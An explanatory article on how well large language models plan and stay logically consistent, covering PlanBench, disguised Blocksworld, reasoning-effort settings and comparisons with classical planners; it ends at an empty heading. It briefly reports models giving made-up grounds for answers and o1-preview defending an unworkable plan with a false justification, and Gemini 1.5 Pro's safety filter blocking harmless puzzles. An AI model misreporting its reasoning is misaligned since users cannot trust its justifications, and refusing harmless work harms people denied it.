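# Planning and logical consistency failures in large language models

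## What planning and logical consistency mean and how they are tested

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. Logical consistency means giving compatible answers to questions whose answers depend on one another. Researchers have tested both in large language models since 2022. The early models did badly, proposing plans that could not work and contradicting themselves from one question to the next. Many readers concluded that the models match patterns in text and do not reason. The models have changed a great deal since then, and their scores depend on the model, its setup and how researchers marked the answers.

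### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

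Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which does not reward valid reasoning as such. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li et al., 2025) adds that people seldom write out proofs or strict deductions, so the training text contains few good examples of them.

One early remedy was to prompt models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought". Jason Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that this improved performance on arithmetic and symbolic problems, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. The written steps help because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so more tokens allow more calculation, and each step becomes input for what follows. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a chain of thought lets models of limited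 depth solve problems they otherwise could not.

Developers went further and trained models, known as reasoning models, to produce long working unprompted. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training method, reinforcement learning, as a loop. The model attempts a problem, a checking program or scoring function grades the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. Over many rounds, the model picks up habits such as backtracking and trying another route.

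OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while o1 solved 74%. Long working doesn't prove good reasoning, since a model can fill pages with errors, and the textbook's advice is to judge a reasoning model by whether its answers are correct.

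### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Developers offer it because reasoning takes time and customers pay for it by the token. OpenAI's developer documentation lists seven levels, from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though most models accept only some of them.

The default reasoning setting matters when interpreting a test result. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do no hidden reasoning unless the user asks for it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, whereas GPT-5.5 defaults to medium effort and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the "none" setting. Two researchers who both report a score for "GPT-5.4" may therefore have measured very different things, because one may have tested it with reasoning switched off. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, so the model may skip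 reasoning on any given request, even at the highest effort level.

A second setting, the cap on output length, can also spoil a test. Hidden working counts towards the cap, so a model can reach it and stop before writing any of the visible answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. If a researcher sets a tight cap and marks every cut-off reply as wrong, the score partly reflects the cap as well as the model's ability.

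### Planning problems and valid plans

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, each with conditions and effects. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate the idea with a delivery. A truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to reach London. There are three kinds of action:

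- **Load** needs the package and the truck to be in the same city. Afterwards the package is in the truck.
- **Drive** needs a road from the truck's city to the next one. Afterwards the truck is in the new city.
- **Unload** needs the package to be in the truck. Afterwards the package is in whatever city the truck is in.

A valid plan is a sequence in which the conditions of every action hold when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. A verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer against the rules without having to find one, goes through the plan line by line and keeps a record of the state:

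| Action | Condition | Met? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | Truck in Paris, package in Paris |
| Load package | Truck and package in the same city | Yes | Truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive to London | Road from Paris to London | Yes | Truck in London, package in truck |
| Unload package | Package in truck | Yes | Truck in London, package in London |

The package is in London, so the plan is valid. If a model proposes drive, load, unload, the verifier stops at the second action, because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. If it proposes only load and drive, every action passes but the goal is not met. In both cases, the verifier can report exactly where the plan fails.

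The same test can be written in symbols, with a state *s* as the set of facts that are true. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set it deletes, del(*a*). The action is possible in *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it produces the new state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is valid if pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ at every step and *s*ₙ contains all the goal facts.

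Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for an international competition between planning programs. One file describes the kinds of object and the actions, and another gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The load action looks like this, with question marks in front of the blanks to fill:

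```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
```

A classical planner is a conventional program that reads these files and searches for a plan. It tries possible actions from the starting state, records the states it reaches, and estimates the remaining distance to decide where to look next. With one truck, ten packages and ten cities, the truck can be in 10 places and each package in 11 (any city, or the truck), which makes 10 × 11¹⁰, or about 259 billion, possible states. If roads join every pair of cities, though, a plan never needs more than 40 actions, which a verifier can check almost instantly. Planning is a convenient test because plans are much harder to find than to check, so researchers can set very hard problems and still mark the answers without error.

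A well-built classical planner returns only valid plans and, given enough time and memory, finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues note that a language model offers neither guarantee, so they checked every plan their models produced with VAL, the standard verifier for PDDL.

Classical planners are one kind of solver, a program that searches systematically for an answer that satisfies formally stated constraints. Other solvers handle timetables, logic puzzles or equations. Solvers use only the information in the formal statement. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a solver is given the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. Asked whether Harry gained knowledge, it can return "uncertain" because the formal translation of the problem left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

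Many everyday planning tasks are not written in PDDL. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning tests, defines planning to also include constraints such as budgets, deadlines and opening hours, so the definition covers travel itineraries and meeting schedules. A program can still check these plans, but someone first has to turn each requirement into a rule it can apply.

### Questions that cannot both be answered yes

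Cheng and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" Exactly one of these questions should be answered yes, so anyone can see that one answer is wrong without knowing any biology. This makes consistency an attractive thing to test. However, passing such a test shows little about whether a model has its facts right, because a model that answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second would be consistent but wrong on both.

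Models also contradict themselves on more ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, built 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and collected ten answers to each question from every model. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked the reverse, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. The model compared hemispheres in one reply to the first question, but in one reply to the second it wrote that "south of" means little between continents.

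The team counted a pair against a model only if its accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors followed a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o mini failed on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, failed on two pairs (0.04%). These figures leave out smaller inconsistencies. Raising Claude's limit to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its failure rate, because on some questions it gave made-up grounds for an answer where it had declined to answer under the lower limit.

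Accuracy on single questions is therefore a poor measure of consistency across related questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point using reworded logic problems.

### How benchmarks score answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The most common score is the share of tasks a model gets right with one attempt at each, which is what Corrêa and colleagues used. Other evaluations let a model try many times and keep the best or most frequent answer, which can change the score a lot. On the AIME, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem, 83% when the answer was the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

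People who depend on a model may care more about whether it succeeds on every attempt. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task and the attempts are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*ᵏ. At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8 that is 43%. Across a whole benchmark, the success rate usually falls more slowly as *k* grows, because the model solves some easy tasks every time and fails others every time. The rate never rises, however, and a model with a high single-attempt score can still be quite inconsistent between attempts.

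The simplest way to grade an answer is to check whether it exactly matches a reference answer. This suits arithmetic, where a problem has one correct answer, but not planning, where several plans can be valid. If a truck has two packages to collect in Paris, it can load either one first, but a grader that accepts only one reference plan would reject the other order. Exact matching also rewards guessing when there are few possible answers. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions with the answers true, false and unknown, Cheng and colleagues cite a score of 33.63% for the early model LLaMA-13B, compared with 33.33% for random guessing.

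A verifier avoids both problems, since it accepts any valid plan and a model is very unlikely to produce a valid 40-action plan by luck. Where answers are free text and no verifier exists, researchers often use another language model as the judge. This works better for some judgements than others. Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to label the reasoning in each response as supporting yes, no or neither. They repeated the labelling with a stronger judge for three of the models they tested, and the two judges agreed on 99.3% of responses. When they asked a model to sort the contradictions into finer types, agreement was only moderate.

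### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes test questions or close copies of them. Public benchmarks end up on websites and in papers, where developers also collect training text. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

The obvious defence is to write new questions, as Corrêa and colleagues did when they generated 45 tasks for each of eight types of planning problem. Another is to obfuscate the task by replacing its meaningful names with random or misleading ones while keeping the logic the same. PlanBench, an influential test based on stacking blocks, did this in 2023. A classical planner performs identically on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

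Neither defence is complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro's visible working showed that it often recognised an obfuscated task from its structure alone, for instance identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with every word scrambled. This happened consistently for four of the eight problem types and never for the other four. Such recognition is a problem if the researcher wants to find out whether the model could have devised a strategy itself. Otherwise, knowing a standard strategy for Sokoban is no more cheating for a model than for a person.

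### Two forms of the claim

The claim that language models cannot plan or reason has a strong and a weak form, which writers often fail to distinguish. Corrêa and colleagues summarize the strong form as the view that the models are sophisticated pattern matchers that produce fluent text but cannot work through a problem with many steps. The weak form is that models cannot *reliably* solve even simple planning tasks. The same distinction applies to logical consistency, since a model may be able to keep its answers consistent and still often fail to.

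The strong form is a claim about what is possible, so successes count against it if memory and luck cannot explain them. New tasks, long plans and a verifier largely rule out those explanations. Failures support the strong form much less than they seem to, because a model may fail when its reasoning effort is set to none, when it has too little space to finish its answer, or when the question is ambiguous. Establishing the strong form would require failures that persist after researchers remove these obstacles, or an argument that the way the models work rules out success. Some critics accept the successes but call them pattern matching, which shifts the dispute from what models can do to how they do it.

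The weak form is a claim about how often models succeed, so a single impressive plan does not refute it and a single silly mistake barely supports it. Testing it requires many tasks, repeated attempts, and a record of the model, date and settings, since one model's success rate is weak evidence of its successor's. It also requires a standard for how reliable a model must be. A model that succeeds 95% of the time is very useful for drafting delivery plans that a verifier will check. But if it sends out the trucks itself on twenty independent jobs, the chance that all twenty go right is about 36%.

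## Stacking blocks in PlanBench

Much of the early evidence that language models cannot plan comes from puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned these puzzles into a test for language models. The group, at Arizona State University, later tested new models on the same 600 problems, so the scores are a fair measure of how the models improved.

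### The rules of Blocksworld

Planning researchers call the puzzle Blocksworld, and they were testing planning programs on it long before large language models existed. Some blocks stand on a table, either directly on it or on top of one another, and a single hand can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

- **Pick up** lifts a block off the table. The block must be on the table and clear, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block.
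- **Put down** sets a block on the table. The hand must be holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty.
- **Unstack** lifts one block off another. The upper block must be clear and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the upper block, and the lower one is clear.
- **Stack** sets one block on another. The hand must be holding the first block, and the second must be clear. Afterwards the hand is empty, the first block is clear and the second is not.

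Moving a block therefore always takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down.

### A problem in six steps

Suppose C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C. This six-step plan works:

| Step | Action | Conditions, all met | Blocks afterwards | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | C on A; A and B on the table | Empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | A and B on the table | Holds C |
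| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table | Empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | A and C on the table | Holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B on C; A and C on the table | Empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | B on C; C on the table | Holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C; C on the table | Empty |

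No shorter plan exists. A and B both have to leave the table, and C has to come off A before A can move, so all three blocks must move at least once, and each move takes two actions.

The puzzle is harder than it looks because completing either half of the goal first blocks the other. If the hand puts A on B first, B is stuck under A and cannot go onto C. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck at the bottom of a pile of three. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. It caused problems for early programs that worked on goals one at a time.

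A planner that puts A on B too early can still recover by taking A off, putting B on C and then putting A back on B. The full plan is valid but inefficient, at ten actions.

### How PlanBench tests a model

A program generates random Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest solutions take 2 to 16 actions. A second program translates the problems from PDDL into English by filling in a stock sentence for each fact and action. The prompt gives the model the rules, usually one solved example, and then a new problem. The model writes its plan with one action per line, a program converts the lines back into PDDL, and a verifier checks the result. If the program cannot find a plan in the reply, the reply counts as wrong.

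In one example, the goal was to put an orange block on a red one, and GPT-4 first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Its plan had six actions when four were enough, but the verifier accepted it because the basic test does not require the shortest plan.

Writing plans is only one of eight types of task. The others use the same blocks and rules to test related skills, and Valmeekam and colleagues scored them by program too. These are the results for GPT-4 and for Instruct-GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model:

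| Task | Instruct-GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 6.8% | 34.3% |
| Write a plan with the lowest cost | 5.8% | 33.0% |
| Judge whether a given plan works, and say what is wrong if it fails | 12.0% | 58.6% |
| Predict the state after a given series of actions | 0.6% | 31.8% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 6.6% | 48.1% |
| Spot the pattern in an example plan and extend it | 9.8% | 28.2% |
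| Reuse the first part of an example plan | 17.0% | 65.3% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goals in a different order | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The high scores in the last row are weak evidence of planning ability, because the prompt for that task already contains a correct answer and the model only has to copy it. Instruct-GPT-3 did this about as well as GPT-4, though it produced hardly any correct plans of its own. The prediction task is more informative. It requires no search, since the model only has to apply each action to the blocks in turn, yet GPT-4 got the final state right less than a third of the time. The marking was strict, with one wrong fact making the whole answer wrong, but a model that often loses track of where the blocks are will struggle to write a long plan.

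### Mystery Blocksworld

Words like "stack" and "table" could help a model in a way that has little to do with planning, because its training text is full of people stacking things. The group therefore made a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same logic under misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack":

| | Plain Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block A | Attack object A |
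| First condition | A is clear | Province object A |
| Second condition | A is on the table | Planet object A |
| Third condition | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Result | The hand holds A | Pain object A |

"Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome", and one block being on another becomes one object "craving" another. The six-step plan above becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B". Another version replaces the names with random strings such as "wio5amhq7814n006".

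Disguising problems to test planning programs is a practice older than language models. Drew McDermott included disguised problems in the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs were general and did not rely on special knowledge of familiar puzzles.

### Scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran OpenAI's models of the time on all 600 problems, with one solved example in the prompt and a single attempt at each. The table gives the number of valid plans:

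| Model | Plain | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 (1%) | 0 | 1 |
| Instruct-GPT-3 | 41 (7%) | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 (6%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 (34%) | 26 | 12 |

Changes to the method made little difference on plain problems. GPT-4 solved 214 when asked to write down the state of the blocks at every step, and GPT-3 solved 122, or about 20%, after extra training on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems. On Mystery problems, writing out the states raised GPT-4's total from 26 to 54, which is still only 9%.

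The team also marked GPT-4's plans under much looser rules, which allowed any action at any time and never let an action undo an earlier fact. A plan could then fail only by leaving out an action that some part of the goal needed, yet about 39% of the plans still failed. Leaving out a needed action is a worse mistake than putting moves in the wrong order or forgetting an obstacle.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success these models had was probably pattern matching, since a model that was reasoning should still solve a problem after the names in it are changed. That was a reasonable description of GPT-4 in 2023, which solved a third of the problems in familiar words and almost none in unfamiliar ones.

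### How people did

The same study gave 50 people one plain problem each, picked at random from the 600, after showing them the rules and an example. Of the 50 people, 39 (78%) gave a valid plan, and 35 of those 39 found a shortest one without being asked to. The group as a whole did far better than GPT-4.

This human baseline is rough, because with only 50 answers the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. The participants also saw only plain problems, so the study has no human score for Mystery Blocksworld. More than a fifth of them failed a puzzle with at most five blocks, so a score below 100% does not by itself prove that a model cannot plan.

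### o1-preview in 2024

Models without long hidden reasoning kept improving on plain problems but not on disguised ones. By September 2024, the best of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of plain Blocksworld problems, and none had reached 5% on Mystery. That month OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on the old problems and some new ones in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" is their term for a large reasoning model. They compared it with Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner.

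| Problems | Solved example in the prompt? | o1-preview | Average time | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 plain | No | 97.8% | 40 seconds | 100% |
| 600 Mystery | No | 52.8% | 83 seconds | 100% |
| 600 Mystery | Yes | 41.6% | 82 seconds | 100% |
| 600 with random names | No | 37.3% | 111 seconds | 100% |

Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. One hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Anyone who already had a problem written in PDDL had no reason to use o1-preview instead of Fast Downward.

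o1-preview solved 52.8% of the 600 Mystery problems without an example in the prompt and 41.6% of the same problems with one. On 600 problems, a gap of 11 points is too large to put down to luck. The drop is odd because an example had helped GPT-4, which went from solving 1 Mystery problem to solving 26. The paper doesn't explain o1-preview's result. OpenAI was advising users to keep o1 prompts "simple and direct", and perhaps the example distracted a model that would have worked the problem out from the rules anyway.

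The random names were a check for contamination. The misleading names had been public for some time, so o1-preview might have seen them, or a translation of them, in training. It can't have seen newly generated random strings, yet it solved 37.3% of the problems that used them, where earlier models had solved almost none. The lower score doesn't show that memory had helped with the misleading names, because the team had also rewritten the prompt, and long random strings may be harder to copy accurately.

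Length was a bigger problem for o1-preview than names. On 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, where the shortest plans took 20 to 40 actions, its score fell to 23.6%, and most of its successes needed fewer than 28 actions. A fixed chance of error at each action cannot explain this drop. Every plan in the original set has at least two actions, so a score of 97.8% implies a success rate of at least 98.9% per action, which would leave about 64% of plans correct over 40 actions. Either each step became harder as the number of blocks grew, or something else interfered. The team noticed that o1-preview's hidden reasoning stopped getting longer on the harder problems, and suspected a limit that OpenAI had set. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested later models on problems with hundreds of blocks.

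The team also made 100 problems impossible by adding a goal that contradicted the others, for example that C must be on D while D is on C. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full but unworkable plan for the other 54. With random names, it recognised only 16 of the 100 and declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. In one reply to an impossible problem, it argued that a goal condition was met because it had been true at some point during the plan. For someone relying on the model, such an answer would be worse than a plain failure because it looks like a solution and comes with a justification.

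*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a fuller study by the same group (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found much the same pattern on a second kind of puzzle, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. o1-preview solved 94% of 200 plain problems and 52% of a disguised set. o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, was much weaker on blocks, solving 56.6% of plain problems and 3.5% of those disguised with random names.

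### Scores of 2026 models

The most useful recent figures come from La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a paper that now covers models in use in 2026. Its main subject is a system that passes the search to a classical planner, but the team also tested each model on its own. They used 50 problems from each set, ran every test three times and averaged the results:

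| PlanBench set | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 97.0% |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | 49.3% | 96.8% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 97.5% |
| Depots (crates, trucks and hoists) | 21.3% | 99.2% |

By these numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash has nearly solved the test that every model before o1 failed, and the misleading names no longer affect its performance.

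The marking was less reliable than in the earlier studies. Instead of using a verifier, La Malfa and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, compare each plan with a reference plan, so some valid plans may have failed and some faulty ones passed. When GPT-5-mini marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the highest and lowest scores on Mystery Blocksworld differed by 6 points. A difference of a few points may therefore not mean much, but this variation cannot explain a gap of 64. GPT-5-mini was also not passing every plan, since it failed two-thirds of GPT-5.4's.

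The gap might exist because GPT-5.4's reasoning is off by default. La Malfa and colleagues do not state the reasoning effort for any model in the paper or its appendix, so this is unconfirmed. Their other results are mixed evidence. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model that reasons by default, averaged 76.6% on the same four sets, against about 28% for GPT-5.4, which would be strange if GPT-5.4 had been reasoning too. But GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5-mini by 85% to 24% on the paper's test of arranging meetings, which would be unexpected if its reasoning had been off. The default setting is still a plausible explanation, and a rerun at high effort would be an easy way to check it.

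OpenAI advises people switching to GPT-5.4 from its reasoning model o3 to set reasoning effort to medium or high, and people switching from GPT-4.1, which did no hidden reasoning, to start with "none". By default, then, GPT-5.4 is a replacement for models like GPT-4.1. A table that compares GPT-5.4 at its default setting with a model that reasons by default is comparing the two companies' default settings as well as the two models.

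Blocksworld prompts can make this worse. The group's prompt without an example ends with "Just give the actions in the plan." A model without hidden reasoning that follows this instruction has to commit to its first action before working anything out, while a model with hidden reasoning can follow it and still work out the problem first. OpenAI instead recommends that users who keep the "none" setting ask the model to outline its steps before answering.

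### What renaming can prove

GPT-4 did worse on Mystery Blocksworld than on ordinary Blocksworld, though the two are logically identical. The conclusion that GPT-4 was not reasoning assumes that a real reasoner would do equally well on both. That holds for Fast Downward, which never uses what a name means, but it is a much less safe assumption about people. Someone who reads that C is on A can picture the pile and see that A is stuck, while someone who reads that C craves A has to go back to the rules at every step. Similarly, most people fail Peter Wason's card puzzle, a test of a simple if-then rule, when it uses letters and numbers, but many more pass when a rule of the same form is about who may drink alcohol.

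A lower score on disguised problems shows that a model uses meaning, as people do. To show that it relies on meaning more than people do, researchers would need to test people on the disguised problems too. If people's success rate fell from 78% to, say, 40%, o1-preview's drop from 98% to 53% would be similar to theirs.

A further experiment makes GPT-4's near-total collapse even harder to excuse. Valmeekam and colleagues added a full key to the Mystery prompt, explaining for example that "province" means clear and "attack" means pick up. They also suggested that the model translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back. GPT-4's score rose only to 10%, although it could solve about 35% of the problems when they were stated in plain words.

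Misleading new names replace the true meaning with a false one, which can cause problems unrelated to planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers to Mystery problems because its safety filter flagged them as possibly dangerous content. Random strings avoid this problem, but they are long and easy to miscopy.

Success on disguised problems is easier to interpret than failure, provided the model has not learned the disguise. Gemini 3 Flash's 97% is strong evidence against the view that models can plan only in familiar words. The evidence would be stronger with newly invented names, since "attack", "feast" and "craves" have been public for years. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) changed the form of the puzzle as well as its vocabulary, recasting Blocksworld as an unfamiliar task about rewriting a graph, a network of points and links. Gemini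 3.0 Pro did less well on the graph version, probably because it had not seen the task in that form in training. Its plans were still close to the shortest possible in both versions, and it sometimes solved graph problems that were harder than the matching Blocksworld problems. Unfamiliarity hurt its performance far less than it had hurt GPT-4's.

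## Language models against planning programs on competition tasks

A meaningful comparison of language models and planners needs tasks that are hard for both, but PlanBench's original problems are trivial for a planner. Corrêa and colleagues based their comparison on the International Planning Competition, for which researchers devised PDDL. The first version of their study, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, appeared in November 2025 and covered three language models and one planner. The revised version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models and a stronger planner.

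### The contest and its totals

The team's 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight types, cover the same range of sizes as the 2023 competition's tasks. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other puzzles and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the verifier VAL checked its plan. The planners ran on a single processor core, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The team then repeated the test on obfuscated tasks, in which random strings replaced the names.

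| System | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 (68%) | 231 (64%) |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 (65%) | Unaffected by names |
| GPT-5 | 205 (57%) | 152 (42%) |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 (57%) | Unaffected by names |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 (44%) | 93 (26%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 (43%) | 146 (41%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 (6%) | 0 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the plain tasks. LAMA is an established planner from 2010, and Scorpion Maidu is a newer one. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more plain tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a gap small enough to be luck, since each model had a single attempt. On obfuscated tasks, Gemini solved three fewer. Both results put it roughly level with a good planner.

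The difference between OpenAI's models is much larger than any of these gaps. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 plain tasks without hidden reasoning. GPT-5, which was released four months later and reasons before answering, solved 205.

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 actions, far more than any plan o1-preview got right in 2024. A model with a 50% chance of getting 500 actions in a row right makes about one error per 700 actions.

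### Where each side wins

GPT-5 and LAMA have almost the same total, but they reached it by solving different tasks. These are the plain-task results from the first version of the study, out of 45 for each type:

| Type | The job | Longest LAMA plan | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 21 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 252 | 18 | 38 | 38 |
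| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | 62 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 212 | 33 | 27 | 22 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 860 | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | Stack blocks | 1,194 | 28 | 21 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 1,438 | 45 | 35 | 23 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 1,194 | 34 | 14 | 6 |

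A language model can beat a planner on tasks that have a simple method, because it only has to spot the method and write out the plan. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to the gate, and each spanner works only once, so the obvious approach is to pick up every spanner on the way. The planner LAMA estimates its distance from the goal partly by ignoring the facts that actions delete. Under this simplification a used spanner stays usable, so one spanner seems to be enough for all the nuts, and collecting more doesn't improve the estimate. In Childsnack, the simple method is to make the allergy-safe sandwiches before anything else uses up the ingredients.

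Miconic has a simple method too, since the lift can deliver passengers one at a time, yet GPT-5 failed 10 of the 45 tasks and LAMA failed none. The likely reason is plan length, because a task with 470 passengers needs well over a thousand actions and a single mistake makes the plan invalid. Rovers combines long plans with many interacting rules about cameras, samples and transmissions. Sokoban, by contrast, is hard because it has no simple general method, and a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so the solver has to look ahead.

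LAMA and GPT-5 do well on different types of task, so a user could solve more by running both. Using the better system for each type would solve 254 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone. VAL can check both plans with almost no computation, so the user would not need to know in advance which system suits a task.

### Does recognising a puzzle explain the obfuscated scores?

Obfuscation hurt the models by very different amounts. The first version of the study gives these changes, from plain to obfuscated:

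| Type | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 21 → 12 | 21 → 28 | 19 → 3 |
| Childsnack | 38 → 33 | 38 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile | 10 → 3 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic | 35 → 28 | 23 → 9 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 14 → 10 | 6 → 8 | 9 → 5 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 7 | 9 → 5 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner | 45 → 38 | 30 → 39 | 38 → 34 |
| Transport | 27 → 21 | 22 → 27 | 16 → 9 |

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on inferring what an agent is trying to achieve, takes drops like these as confirmation that recent progress rests on world knowledge rather than symbolic search. That explanation fits DeepSeek R1's results on Blocksworld and Sokoban. It fits GPT-5 poorly, since GPT-5 kept about three-quarters of its total, and it fits the two Gemini models even less well, since they kept 94%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens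 on obfuscated tasks, so it had needed less reasoning when the tasks had their original names.

World knowledge could still have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its visible working showed that it recognised four of the eight types, including Sokoban, despite the random strings. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this does not explain its score. If it did, the losses should be heavy in the four types that Gemini never recognised.

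The totals make a large loss on the unrecognised task types unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks after obfuscation. Even if all 14 were among the 180 tasks of unrecognised types, the loss there would be under 8%. It could be larger only if the model solved more tasks of the recognised types after obfuscation. Recognition would not explain such a gain, because the plain version already reveals what the puzzle is, but chance could. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 32 tasks in four types and gained 23 in the others, for a net loss of 9.

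The argument also assumes that a model's visible reasoning is complete, but a model might use a familiar strategy without naming the puzzle. Even so, recognising Sokoban helps a model only with general strategy. It still has to find and write a valid plan for a new layout in which every square and box is named by a random string.

### Cost and guarantees

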